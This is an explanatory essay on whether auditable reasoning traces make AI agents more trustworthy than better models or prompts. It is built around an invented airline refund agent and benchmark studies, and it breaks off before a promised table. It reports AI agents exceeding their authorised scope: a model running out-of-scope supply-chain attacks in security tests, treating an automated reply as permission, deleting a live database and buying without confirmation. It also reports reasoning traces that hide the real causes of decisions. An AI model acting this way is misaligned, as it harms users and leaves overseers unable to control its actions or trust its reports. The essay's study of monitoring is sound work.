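# Do mandatory, auditable reasoning traces make AI agents' decisions more trustworthy than better models or better prompts?

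## What is a mandatory reasoning trace, and what would make an agent's decision trustworthy?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that change something outside the model, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying out money. A reasoning trace is any written record of an agent's reasons for a decision, and it is mandatory when the system blocks the agent from acting without one. The requirement is meant to make the agent's decisions more trustworthy. But a developer can also buy a stronger model or write clearer instructions, so the requirement has to work better than those options or add to their benefits.

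In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe the language model as an agent's reasoning engine, to which the agent adds memory, tools and a loop that feeds the result of each action into the next step. Researchers disagree about what separates an agent from a chatbot. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set criteria for inclusion rather than try to settle the question. A system had to work with little human oversight, pursue broad goals by making at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions across different tasks.

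### Where written reasoning came from

A chain of thought is the text a model generates while it works on a task, before its answer or action. It can affect the answer because a language model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the technique famous in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using problems such as how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 (5 + 6 = 11). They put eight worked examples with the steps written out into the prompt, and Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, reached the best score then known on a standard set of maths word problems. The gains appeared only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with no steps.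 Wei and colleagues also called the chain an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, while conceding that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind an answer. In October of the same year, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to agents in *ReAct*, where the model alternates between a thought, an action and an observation of the result. They expanded the agent's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model could write. A thought from L doesn't change the outside world; it is only added to the context, the text the model reads before its next step. With one or two worked examples, ReAct beat methods that had trained on thousands of tasks, by 34 percentage points in a text game of household chores and by 10 on a shopping site. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later attributed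 such gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks rather than to the interleaved thoughts.

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, proposed a different use for the same text, which she called externalized reasoning oversight. A model would reason in writing, and automated tools would scan that writing before an action went ahead, stopping the action and raising an alarm if they found unacceptable reasoning. She argued that this would require tests of whether the writing reflects the reasoning that produced the output, models that pass those tests, and tools good enough to oversee what the models write. She also warned that training a model to write reasoning that people approve of might teach it to obscure the rest. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which she posted in July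 2023, supported her concern about authenticity by reporting that models sometimes ignore their own written reasoning.

Users once had to ask for a chain of thought. Developers now train models to produce one unprompted, or to "think out loud", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) puts it. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning with automatic checks, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the attempts whose final answers pass. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives the example of GPT-5 Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before each answer. Because modern agents often produce a chain of thought whether or not anyone requires it, it is harder to tell what a requirement adds.

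### One refund request, three records

People use "trace" for at least three kinds of record, and an invented example helps to keep them apart. An airline has put an agent in charge of refund requests, under a written policy with four rules:

1. If the airline cancels a flight, it refunds the ticket in full.
2. If the passenger cancels, the airline refunds refundable fares only.
3. As an exception to rule 2, the airline refunds a non-refundable fare if the passenger cancels before departure because of illness and sends a doctor's certificate with a date no later than the day of departure.
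4. An employee must approve any refund above €500.

On 3 March a passenger cancels a non-refundable €420 ticket for a flight on 5 March. She writes that she has pneumonia and attaches a certificate. The agent can look up bookings, open attachments and pay refunds. When it looks up her booking, the result also includes her gold status in the airline's frequent-flyer scheme, which is not a factor under the policy. The agent pays the refund.

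| Record | What produces it | What it holds in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The model, in free text, while it works | Non-refundable fare, so normally nothing. But she cancelled because of illness and the certificate has the date 3 March, two days before the flight. Rule 3 fits. 420 is under the 500 limit, so no approval. Pay it. |
| Decision record | The model, in fields that the airline has fixed | **Decision:** refund €420. **Rule:** 3. **Facts:** fare non-refundable; cancellation 3 March; departure 5 March; certificate 3 March. **Sources:** booking, attachment. **Approval:** not necessary under rule 4. |
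| Execution log | The surrounding software, automatically | 10:14:02 request arrives. 10:14:04 booking lookup returns fare, price, departure date, gold status. 10:14:07 attachment opens, returns certificate text. 10:14:21 decision record arrives. 10:14:22 refund tool runs with €420. 10:14:23 bank confirms. |

The chain of thought and the decision record are both reasoning traces. The decision record is shorter and easier to check, because a clerk can compare each field with the booking and the certificate. The chain of thought may include information that has no field in the record, such as a doubt the agent raised and then dropped, but outsiders cannot count on seeing it. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 only 10 of the 30 agents they examined showed detailed action traces with a visible chain of thought, while 6 showed summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls.

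An execution log records what an agent did but not why, so on its own it is not a reasoning trace. Designers can easily confuse the two. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agents, calls for an audit trail that covers both what the agent did and why. Yet its sample code fills in only the time, session, function name, call phase and any error, so a developer who copied it without adding to it would have no record of the agent's reasons.

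The log's great advantage over the other records is that the model does not write it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents' records, ranks an agent's reports about itself as the weakest evidence, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. The survey treats a reasoning trace as text that the model emitted, not as an observation of the computation behind its output. It also distinguishes what happened, what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports the outcome. In the refund case, the log shows what happened, and the certificate supports the payment under rule 3. The log also proves that the agent received the information about gold status, but no reader can tell from the three records whether that information influenced the agent.

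### A stronger model, better instructions, or a gate

If the airline discovers that its agent sometimes pays refunds it should refuse, it could replace the language model with a more capable one, which might read certificates more accurately and lose track of the rules less often. It could keep the model and improve the prompt by including the whole policy, adding a few worked cases, and telling the agent to check the rules in order. Or it could change neither and put a gate in the software between the agent and the refund tool.

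A gate holds the agent's payment request while the software looks for a decision record with every field filled in. If it finds none, it returns an error and the agent has to write one. If it finds one, it stores the record and then lets the payment through. With only a prompt that reads "always give your reasons before paying", the model can fail to follow the instruction and the money still goes out. This simple gate guarantees that a record exists, but not that the record is true or its reasons are good. A stricter gate could also compare the dates in the fields with the booking before it releases the money.

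Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, a proposal for a standard format for such records, state the rule as "no durable state change without a record". Under this rule, an agent cannot store a memory, clear a plan or update an obligation until a record with a verdict exists. They write that the record does not make the underlying model more correct. They compare it to a flight recorder, which does not fly the aircraft, and to a write-ahead log, a file in which a database notes each change before making it so that it can recover after a crash. Both are useful because of what people later do with them. The comparison is helpful, but it makes decision records seem a little more reliable than they are. A flight recorder takes the altitude from an instrument, whereas a decision record takes its reasons from the model whose decision is in question. Chang and Chang also leave the full test of their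 system to future work, so their case rests on design arguments rather than measured results.

Visible reasoning is weaker without a gate. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls ReAct-style agents transparent, because a developer can follow their thoughts and actions to find where a run went wrong, but also "trust-light by design". Their safety limits usually come from the tools around them, and small errors can accumulate over a long task.

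The airline can combine these approaches, and a sensible one probably would run a reasoning model with a careful prompt behind a gate. But the approaches overlap, which makes them hard to compare. ReAct is a way of prompting that also produces a trace, and a reasoning model is a stronger model that also produces one. If the airline upgrades its model, rewrites its prompt and installs a gate in the same month, and wrong refunds fall by half, it can't tell how much of the drop came from the gate. To find out, it would have to keep the model and prompt fixed, add only the gate, and compare the improvement with what it would have gained by spending the same money on a better model or prompt.

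### Four tests of a trustworthy decision

Trust is an attitude the airline's staff may have towards the agent, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that attitude. One can change without the other. For example, fluent explanations might lead the staff to trust the agent more and stop checking refunds, even though the error rate hasn't changed. "More trustworthy" is still too vague to measure, because it combines four different questions about a decision.

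**Is the decision right?** The refund agent's decision is right if the policy and the facts support the outcome. One correct refund is only weak evidence that the agent will decide correctly again. The airline needs to know the agent's reliability, meaning how consistently it decides correctly when it sees the same request ten times, or when a passenger words the request differently or sends a blurry certificate. A stronger model and better instructions are direct attempts to improve reliability.

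**Are the stated reasons the real ones?** Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the factors that produced the decision. The airline could test this by rerunning the pneumonia request with only the gold status removed. If the agent now tends to refuse, the status contributed to the original decision, and a trace that cites only rule 3 left it out. The original refund was still correct, but the agent may wrongly refuse the next passenger who has pneumonia and no gold status.

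**Can others catch errors?** A monitor is a person or another model that reads an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, and flags problems. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence whether the agent is behaving as intended. Suppose the certificate is dated 8 March, but the agent misread it as 3 March. The €420 payment alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a decision record that gives the date as 3 March lets the monitor check it against the attachment. However, a monitor that reads only the trace will find only what the agent considered, which may not include the possibility that the certificate was forged.

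A decision is auditable if an independent party can obtain a complete, unaltered record and check the decision against it. That party may be a regulator, or a lawyer for a passenger whom the airline refused, who arrives months later with no reason to take the airline's word. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the auditor's job into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. If the airline kept neither the certificate nor its date, no auditor can tell whether rule 3 applied, however many other events are in the log. The paper classifies such cases as "undecidable", separate from compliance and violation.

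An agent can pass some of these tests and fail others. One agent might overlook rule 3, refuse the sick passenger a refund and record its real reason, "non-refundable fare, rule 2". The decision is wrong, but any clerk could catch the error and any auditor could reconstruct how it happened. Another agent might decide almost every request correctly but leave only a list of payments. The airline may well prefer the second agent for €40 refunds, while a passenger contesting a wrongful refusal would prefer the first because it recorded its reasons.

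## Does forced reasoning improve decisions more than a better prompt or a stronger model?

If the airline cares only whether its refund agent decides correctly, the most relevant evidence on whether a gate would help comes from experiments that gave customer-service agents a private place to write down their thoughts. The space usually helped a little, and worked examples of what to write there helped a lot more. Forcing agents to write before every step hurt more often than it helped.

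### When writing out the steps helps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each small piece of text it generates. Writing out its steps lets it spread a long problem over many pieces and read its intermediate results back as input. For example, a passenger books three tickets with two checked bags each, on an airline that gives ordinary members one free bag per ticket and charges $50 for each extra bag. Once the model has written "six bags, three free, three extra", it only has to multiply three by $50. A model that answers immediately has to get from the request to $150 without writing down any of those intermediate numbers.

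Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If the model writes "two extra", the next step multiplies the wrong number. Writing also doesn't supply missing facts. An agent that can't contact the doctor can write a page about a doctor's certificate without discovering that it's forged. If a rule has a single condition that the agent already checks correctly, there is no intermediate result worth storing.

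The order of the text matters too. The sample decision record for the pneumonia case began with "refund €420" and gave the rule and the dates afterwards. If a model fills in those fields from top to bottom, it writes the reasons too late for them to affect the choice, unless it has already worked through them in its chain of thought. An airline that hopes to improve decisions with such a record should put the dates and the rule first and the decision last.

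*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) argues that chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, where a problem breaks down into exact steps. The paper predates most of the reasoning models now in use, but the distinction is still useful. A refund agent takes an exact step when it compares a certificate's date with a departure date, but not when it judges whether a rambling email describes an illness. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper among several that found marginal or inconsistent benefits from reasoning traces when an agent uses tools and talks to a person at the same time, as a refund agent does.

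### Scoring an agent that has to be right every time

Most of the tests below use τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated shop or airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools for changing orders or bookings, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the correct state.

One success rate doesn't tell the airline how often the agent will handle the same kind of request correctly. The benchmark therefore reports pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If p_t is the agent's success rate on task t and there are T tasks, then

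pass^k = (p_1^k + p_2^k + … + p_T^k) / T

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8, the chance of getting the same request right eight times in a row, of 0.90^8, or about 0.43. Raising its success rate to 95% lifts pass^8 to about 0.66. A more familiar measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. That suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works, but not a refund agent, which pays out on its first attempt.

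Agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose a second agent always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.90 rather than 0.43. The airline would much prefer this agent, because staff could identify the kind of request it fails and handle those requests themselves.

### A place to think

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (March 2025) describes a test of a tool that only adds Claude's thought to the log, where Claude can read it before its next step. The article distinguishes this from extended thinking, the company's name for the chain of thought that Claude writes before it starts to respond. The tool lets Claude pause later, for example after a booking lookup returns something unexpected.

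Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet under four conditions on the airline tasks and three on the retail tasks. Each number is the share of tasks on which every run succeeded.

| Tasks | Condition | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No tool, no extended thinking | 0.332 | 0.206 | 0.148 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| Airline | Extended thinking | 0.412 | 0.290 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.160 |
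| Airline | Think tool | 0.404 | 0.254 | 0.186 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| Airline | Think tool and worked prompt | 0.584 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.356 | 0.340 |
| Retail | No tool, no extended thinking | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.643 | 0.607 | 0.583 |
| Retail | Extended thinking | 0.770 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.548 |
| Retail | Think tool | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.685 | 0.650 | 0.626 |

The worked prompt told Claude to use the tool before acting on new results. Claude was to list the rules that applied, check that it had all the necessary information, make sure its plan followed the policy, and look over the tool results for errors. The prompt then gave two filled-in examples, one about cancelling a flight and one that included the baggage calculation above. On the airline tasks, the tool alone raised single-run success by 7 points, while the tool and the worked prompt together raised it by 25. (The post's text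 gives 0.570 against 0.370 for that comparison, a smaller gap than in its table, but the ranking is the same.)

Over five runs, the tool alone made no difference on the airline tasks, where the score was 0.100 with or without it. Anthropic's conclusion that the improvements held up through five runs is true of the retail tasks and of the worked prompt, but not of the tool alone on the airline tasks, where the policy was harder. The table also shows that Claude performed unevenly. If it had succeeded 33.2% of the time on every airline task, its baseline score over five runs would have been 0.004 rather than 0.100, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

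The top airline score doesn't show how much written reasoning helped, because Anthropic didn't test the prompt with worked examples without the tool. The examples contained policy details, such as how many free bags each class of member gets and which payment methods a customer can combine. Claude therefore received better instructions as well as a better-organised place to think, and either could explain the 18-point difference between the tool alone and the tool with the prompt. The prompt also only asked Claude to think first, and no software stopped it from changing a booking without doing so.

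The airline scores are also less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton HAL's leaderboard of AI agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. The same faults affected all four conditions, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the scores themselves. But each task is worth 2 points, so the bare tool's 7-point gain amounts to fewer than four tasks.

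Anthropic also tested a similar tool on SWE-bench, a set of software repair problems, comparing 30 runs with the tool to 144 without it. The tool improved performance by 1.6% on average, a small but statistically significant gain. Anthropic found no improvement when Claude needed only one tool call or several independent ones, or when the task had few constraints. In December 2025 it added a notice to the post recommending extended thinking instead of a separate tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved. The notice gives no new scores, but it suggests that a better model could now do much of what the tool was for.

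### Making the agent think before every step

Li and colleagues compared ordinary agents with agents that had to use a think tool before every step, including each message to the customer. Customers couldn't see the thoughts. They tested five models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and on a set of phone-assistant tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox, with three runs per task. The table gives the percentage of successful runs without and then with enforced thinking.

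| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Enforced thinking lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and pass^2 also in 10 of 15. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, pass^2 fell from 63.5% to 52.5%. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, since DeepSeek's drop on the airline tasks is a single run out of 150. But four of the five models lost at least 4 points on retail, which is hard to attribute to chance alone. Li and colleagues also varied the agents' thinking effort from none to low, medium and high. More thinking didn't reliably improve the results, and in several settings the agents'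 messages to customers became shorter.

A retail case suggests why. A customer wanted to return some items and also cancel a garden hose from a pending order, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. The ordinary agent told her this, and she decided to keep the order. The agent with enforced thinking reasoned about the task privately, then asked her to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule, and she said yes. The agent's reasoning didn't help because the customer, who had to make the decision, never saw it.

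Li and colleagues tested this explanation on 214 pairs of runs in which the agent failed a task with enforced thinking but solved it without. They went back to the last point where the customer could influence the agent's first change to the database, rewrote the agent's message, and let the conversation continue. The table shows how often a wrong first change became the right one, and how often the whole task succeeded.

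| What they added to the message | First change corrected | Task recovered |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no missing information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The agent's private thoughts from the failed run | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Information from the successful run that the customer lacked | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Thoughts from a successful run with enforced thinking | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Showing the customer the failed agent's private thoughts worked about as well as padding the message. Giving her the missing facts corrected the first change nearly twice as often as padding did, which supports the explanation. But it rescued hardly any more tasks than padding, so silence towards the customer can account for only part of the damage. Many of the failures were also partly bad luck, since continuing the conversation from a padded message was enough to recover 19% of them.

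These results count against requiring an agent to always think first, but less against the airline's gate, which would require a record only when money is about to move, not for ordinary messages. The record could also have a field for what the passenger knows about the relevant rule. In the garden hose case, an agent that had to fill in such a field before cancelling might have noticed that it had told the customer nothing. Li and colleagues didn't test a record like that, so for now it is only a plausible fix.

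### What a stronger model buys

A stronger model usually raises the average success rate, but it is less clear whether its reliability improves as much. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and office tasks for a general assistant, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

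Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the agent's confidence. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a problem.

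The airline might still see some benefit over repeated runs. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. For a task with success rate p, their score is (2p − 1)², which they average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, while four successes and one failure score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so an agent can be highly consistent while getting most requests wrong. On Princeton HAL's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that small, older model has a consistency score of 0.76 on the cleaned airline tasks, although it got only 20.5% of them right. In one version of Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, the top agent had almost the same consistency, 0.77, with an accuracy of 83.1%.

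The airline needs an agent that is consistently right, which pass^k measures and the consistency score does not. A model with higher accuracy on every task will have a higher pass^k even if its consistency score stays flat. Very high accuracy also guarantees high consistency. If an agent's average success rate reaches 99%, its consistency score can't be below 0.96, because too few failures remain for its results to vary much. So a strong enough model would solve the problem. The models in the study weren't that strong, and a company that buys one because of its average score may find it less reliable than expected when the same request is repeated.

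Other aspects of reliability improved more. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules on the airline tasks, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning, though reliability improved less than accuracy. This is the best evidence here in favour of written reasoning, but it comes from models trained to reason. The benefit could come from that training, in which case a gate that forces a model without it to write out its reasoning would not reproduce the benefit.

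A newer model can also be better overall but worse in a particular situation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite in simulated security tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such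 activity, and it cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Both findings can be true, since ordinary coding tasks offer far fewer opportunities for misbehaviour than a security test. The airline therefore can't assume that an upgrade will improve every kind of decision.

### What an instruction can and cannot do

AISI also rewrote the instructions to make clearer that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, Help Net Security reports. That suggests the attacks became rarer, but the article gives no rate for the new instructions, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

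Even a large improvement there wouldn't mean the airline would see the same. AISI's new wording made it clearer what was in scope. If an airline's policy already clearly requires approval for refunds above €500, repeating the rule would probably achieve little.

Rare breaches also add up. If a clear instruction left a 1% risk of a breach in each run, independent of the other runs, the chance of at least one breach over 100 runs would be about 63%. That may be acceptable for a €40 refund, but probably not for an action the airline can't undo.

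No instruction makes an action impossible. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They also found that models differ considerably in how much their success depends on the wording of a request, even when the meaning stays the same. A prompt that works in the airline's tests may therefore work less well once passengers phrase requests in their own words. An instruction also covers only the cases its writer thought of. To guarantee that no refund above €500 goes out without approval, the airline needs software that checks the amount before running the refund tool.

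Written reasoning doesn't necessarily stop a model from going out of scope. In AISI's tests, Astra often asked for permission before doing so and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval and went ahead, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

### Comparing all three on one agent

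Li and colleagues came fairly close to a comparison of all three options, although that wasn't their aim. They wrote a short addition to the agent's prompt, telling it to inform customers of relevant facts, rules, options and consequences before asking them to decide. They then tested two models with and without that addition, and with and without enforced thinking. These are the success rates over the retail and airline tasks together:

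| Prompt and thinking | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no enforced thinking | 57.8% | 64.7% |
| Improved prompt, no enforced thinking | 60.6% | 64.9% |
| Original prompt, enforced thinking | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| Improved prompt, enforced thinking | 57.6% | 62.6% |

Switching from GPT-4o to DeepSeek with the original prompt raised the score by about 7 points. Improving GPT-4o's prompt raised its score by about 3, while enforced thinking lowered it by more than 5. On DeepSeek, the improved prompt made almost no difference, and enforced thinking again lowered the score by more than 5 points. Adding the improved prompt to enforced thinking recovered much of the loss, but both models still did better overall with the improved prompt alone.

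Supporters of written reasoning could fairly cite one exception, the airline tasks. GPT-4o did best on them with the improved prompt and enforced thinking together. It succeeded in 48.0% of runs, compared with 45.3% with the prompt alone, and its pass^2 was 33.3% compared with 27.3%. Anthropic's best airline result also came from a scratchpad with good instructions. Perhaps a complicated policy requires enough reasoning that writing it out helps once the agent knows what to write. But the difference in single-run success is only four runs out of 150, which is too small to rely on without another experiment.

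Neither Anthropic nor Li and colleagues tested a gate that checks a decision record, and neither compared the options at equal cost. The change from GPT-4o to DeepSeek-V3.1 is also between two companies' older models, so it is weak evidence of what an upgrade would do for the airline today.

A better experiment would use the refund agent itself and independently vary the model (current or stronger), the prompt (current or improved) and the gate. Some agents would have no gate, some would have to submit a decision record before paying, and some would have to submit a text of the same length that only restated the passenger's request. If restating the request helped as much as giving reasons, the benefit would have come from the pause or the extra computation. All twelve combinations of model, prompt and gate should receive the same policy facts. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem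 with Anthropic's worked prompt, which added better information and a place to think at the same time.

The requests should be new, with answers that people have checked, and many should be ones the airline ought to refuse. The researchers would count wrong refunds and wrong refusals separately, because a gate could reduce wrong refunds just by making every refund harder to issue. An agent that gives up when it can't complete the form would look careful while refusing passengers with valid claims. The researchers would run each request at least eight times to measure pass^8. They would also record the time and money each combination used, then compare the options at equal cost.

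The experiment would have to be much larger than the ones above. Each side of the comparison would need roughly 1,500 independent runs for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating 26 or 50 tasks many times wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The key comparison is between the gate's effect on the current model and its effect on a stronger one. If the decision record helps only the current model, an airline that plans to upgrade anyway shouldn't install a gate for the sake of accuracy. If the record helps both models, and helps more than the shorter text that restates the request, then giving reasons improves decisions even after an upgrade.

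## Does the written reasoning show what drove the decision?

An airline might install a gate both to improve accuracy and to learn why its agent pays refunds, so that it can predict what the agent will do with the next passenger. A decision record helps with that prediction only if the reasons in it are the ones that led the agent to pay. Researchers can test this by giving a model something meant to influence its answer, such as a hint, and checking whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Often the reasoning doesn't, although how often varies enormously with the hint, the model and the way the researchers count.

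### Omitted causes and invented ones

Reasoning is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects the factors that produced the decision. A clerk can judge plausibility by comparing the pneumonia record with the policy, but can't judge faithfulness, because the record would be just as convincing if the agent had a different reason for paying.

Suppose the certificate and the passenger's gold status both made the agent more likely to pay. A record that cites only rule 3 leaves out the gold status, but the reason it gives did affect the decision. Now suppose the agent pays every gold member who claims to be ill, with or without a certificate. The same record then gives a reason that had no effect on the decision. This is worse for the airline, which will keep believing that its agent checks certificates.

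*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Changing a step to its opposite would have to change the conclusion. The conclusion has to depend on the stated steps and not on some unstated motive. The chain has to include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. It also has to be sound, following the rules of logic or whatever law or policy applies. The soundness condition fits badly with the others, because an agent that overlooks rule 3 can still record its real reason for refusing. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement, since a model may itself reason incorrectly, yet they call all four conditions necessary.

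Barez and colleagues also describe two experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying. In the other experiment, a trigonometry prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, but it had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8. Barez and colleagues class the explanation of the addition as incomplete rather than false, which seems generous if the carrying never happened. They class reasoning like the trigonometry derivation as actively misleading.

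A correct answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much each step depends on earlier text that it doesn't logically follow from. For example, step 4 may follow from steps 1 and 2 alone, yet become much less likely if step 3 is missing. They divide this unexplained dependence by the total dependence on earlier steps to get a score for unfaithfulness. On maths problems and questions that require combining several facts, unfaithfulness in reaching the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about it, but had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether it was right. The airline therefore can't infer from a low error rate that its agent's stated reasons are the ones that drove its decisions.

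### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues recount it, they arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern but never mentioned it. When a bias in the prompt favoured a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

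Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure formally:

1. Give the model a question x and record its answer, ŷ.
2. Pick a different option, L, and put a hint in front of the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is L".
3. Record the new chain of thought and the new answer.
4. If the new answer isn't L, set the question aside. If it is, score the chain 1 if it mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't.

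The faithfulness rate is the average score over the questions that remain. Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions, the hint changes 80 answers to the hinted option, and the traces for 20 of those answers mention the hint. The rate is 20/80, or 25%. The other 120 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect to report.

Some of the 80 answers might have changed anyway, since even a small difference in wording can change a close decision. Suppose every question has four options, and 12 other answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If accidental changes are equally likely to land on any option, about 6 of the 80 answers reached the hinted option by accident, and the hint caused the other 74 or so. If all 20 mentions belong to those 74, the corrected rate is 27%. The correction is small here because the hint worked often,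 but accidental changes could make up much of the total for a hint that rarely works.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) describes their design in *Lie to Me*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from two benchmarks, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The hints were an expert's opinion, a reference to an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, an answer in the question's metadata (the hidden labels attached to a file), grading code that revealed the expected answer, and an answer that someone had obtained without authorisation. A Claude model then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint.

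When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so saving space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

A low rate of mentioning the hint is good evidence that traces leave out real causes, because the researcher knows that the hint changed the answers. A high rate is weaker evidence of faithfulness because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the other steps in the trace affected the answer, or that the model mentioned causes nobody had planted. The airline can only test for factors it already suspects, such as gold status.

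### Twelve models in 2026

Young repeated the experiment in February and March 2026 on 12 open-weight models from 9 model families. The study used 498 questions and six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that added text changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters each had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

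How often a model acknowledged a hint depended at least as much on the type of hint as on the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged the grading hint 96.4% of the time but the professor's opinion only 24.2% of the time. The table gives the rates over all 12 models, measured first with a keyword search combined with a panel of three other language models, and then with Claude Sonnet 4.

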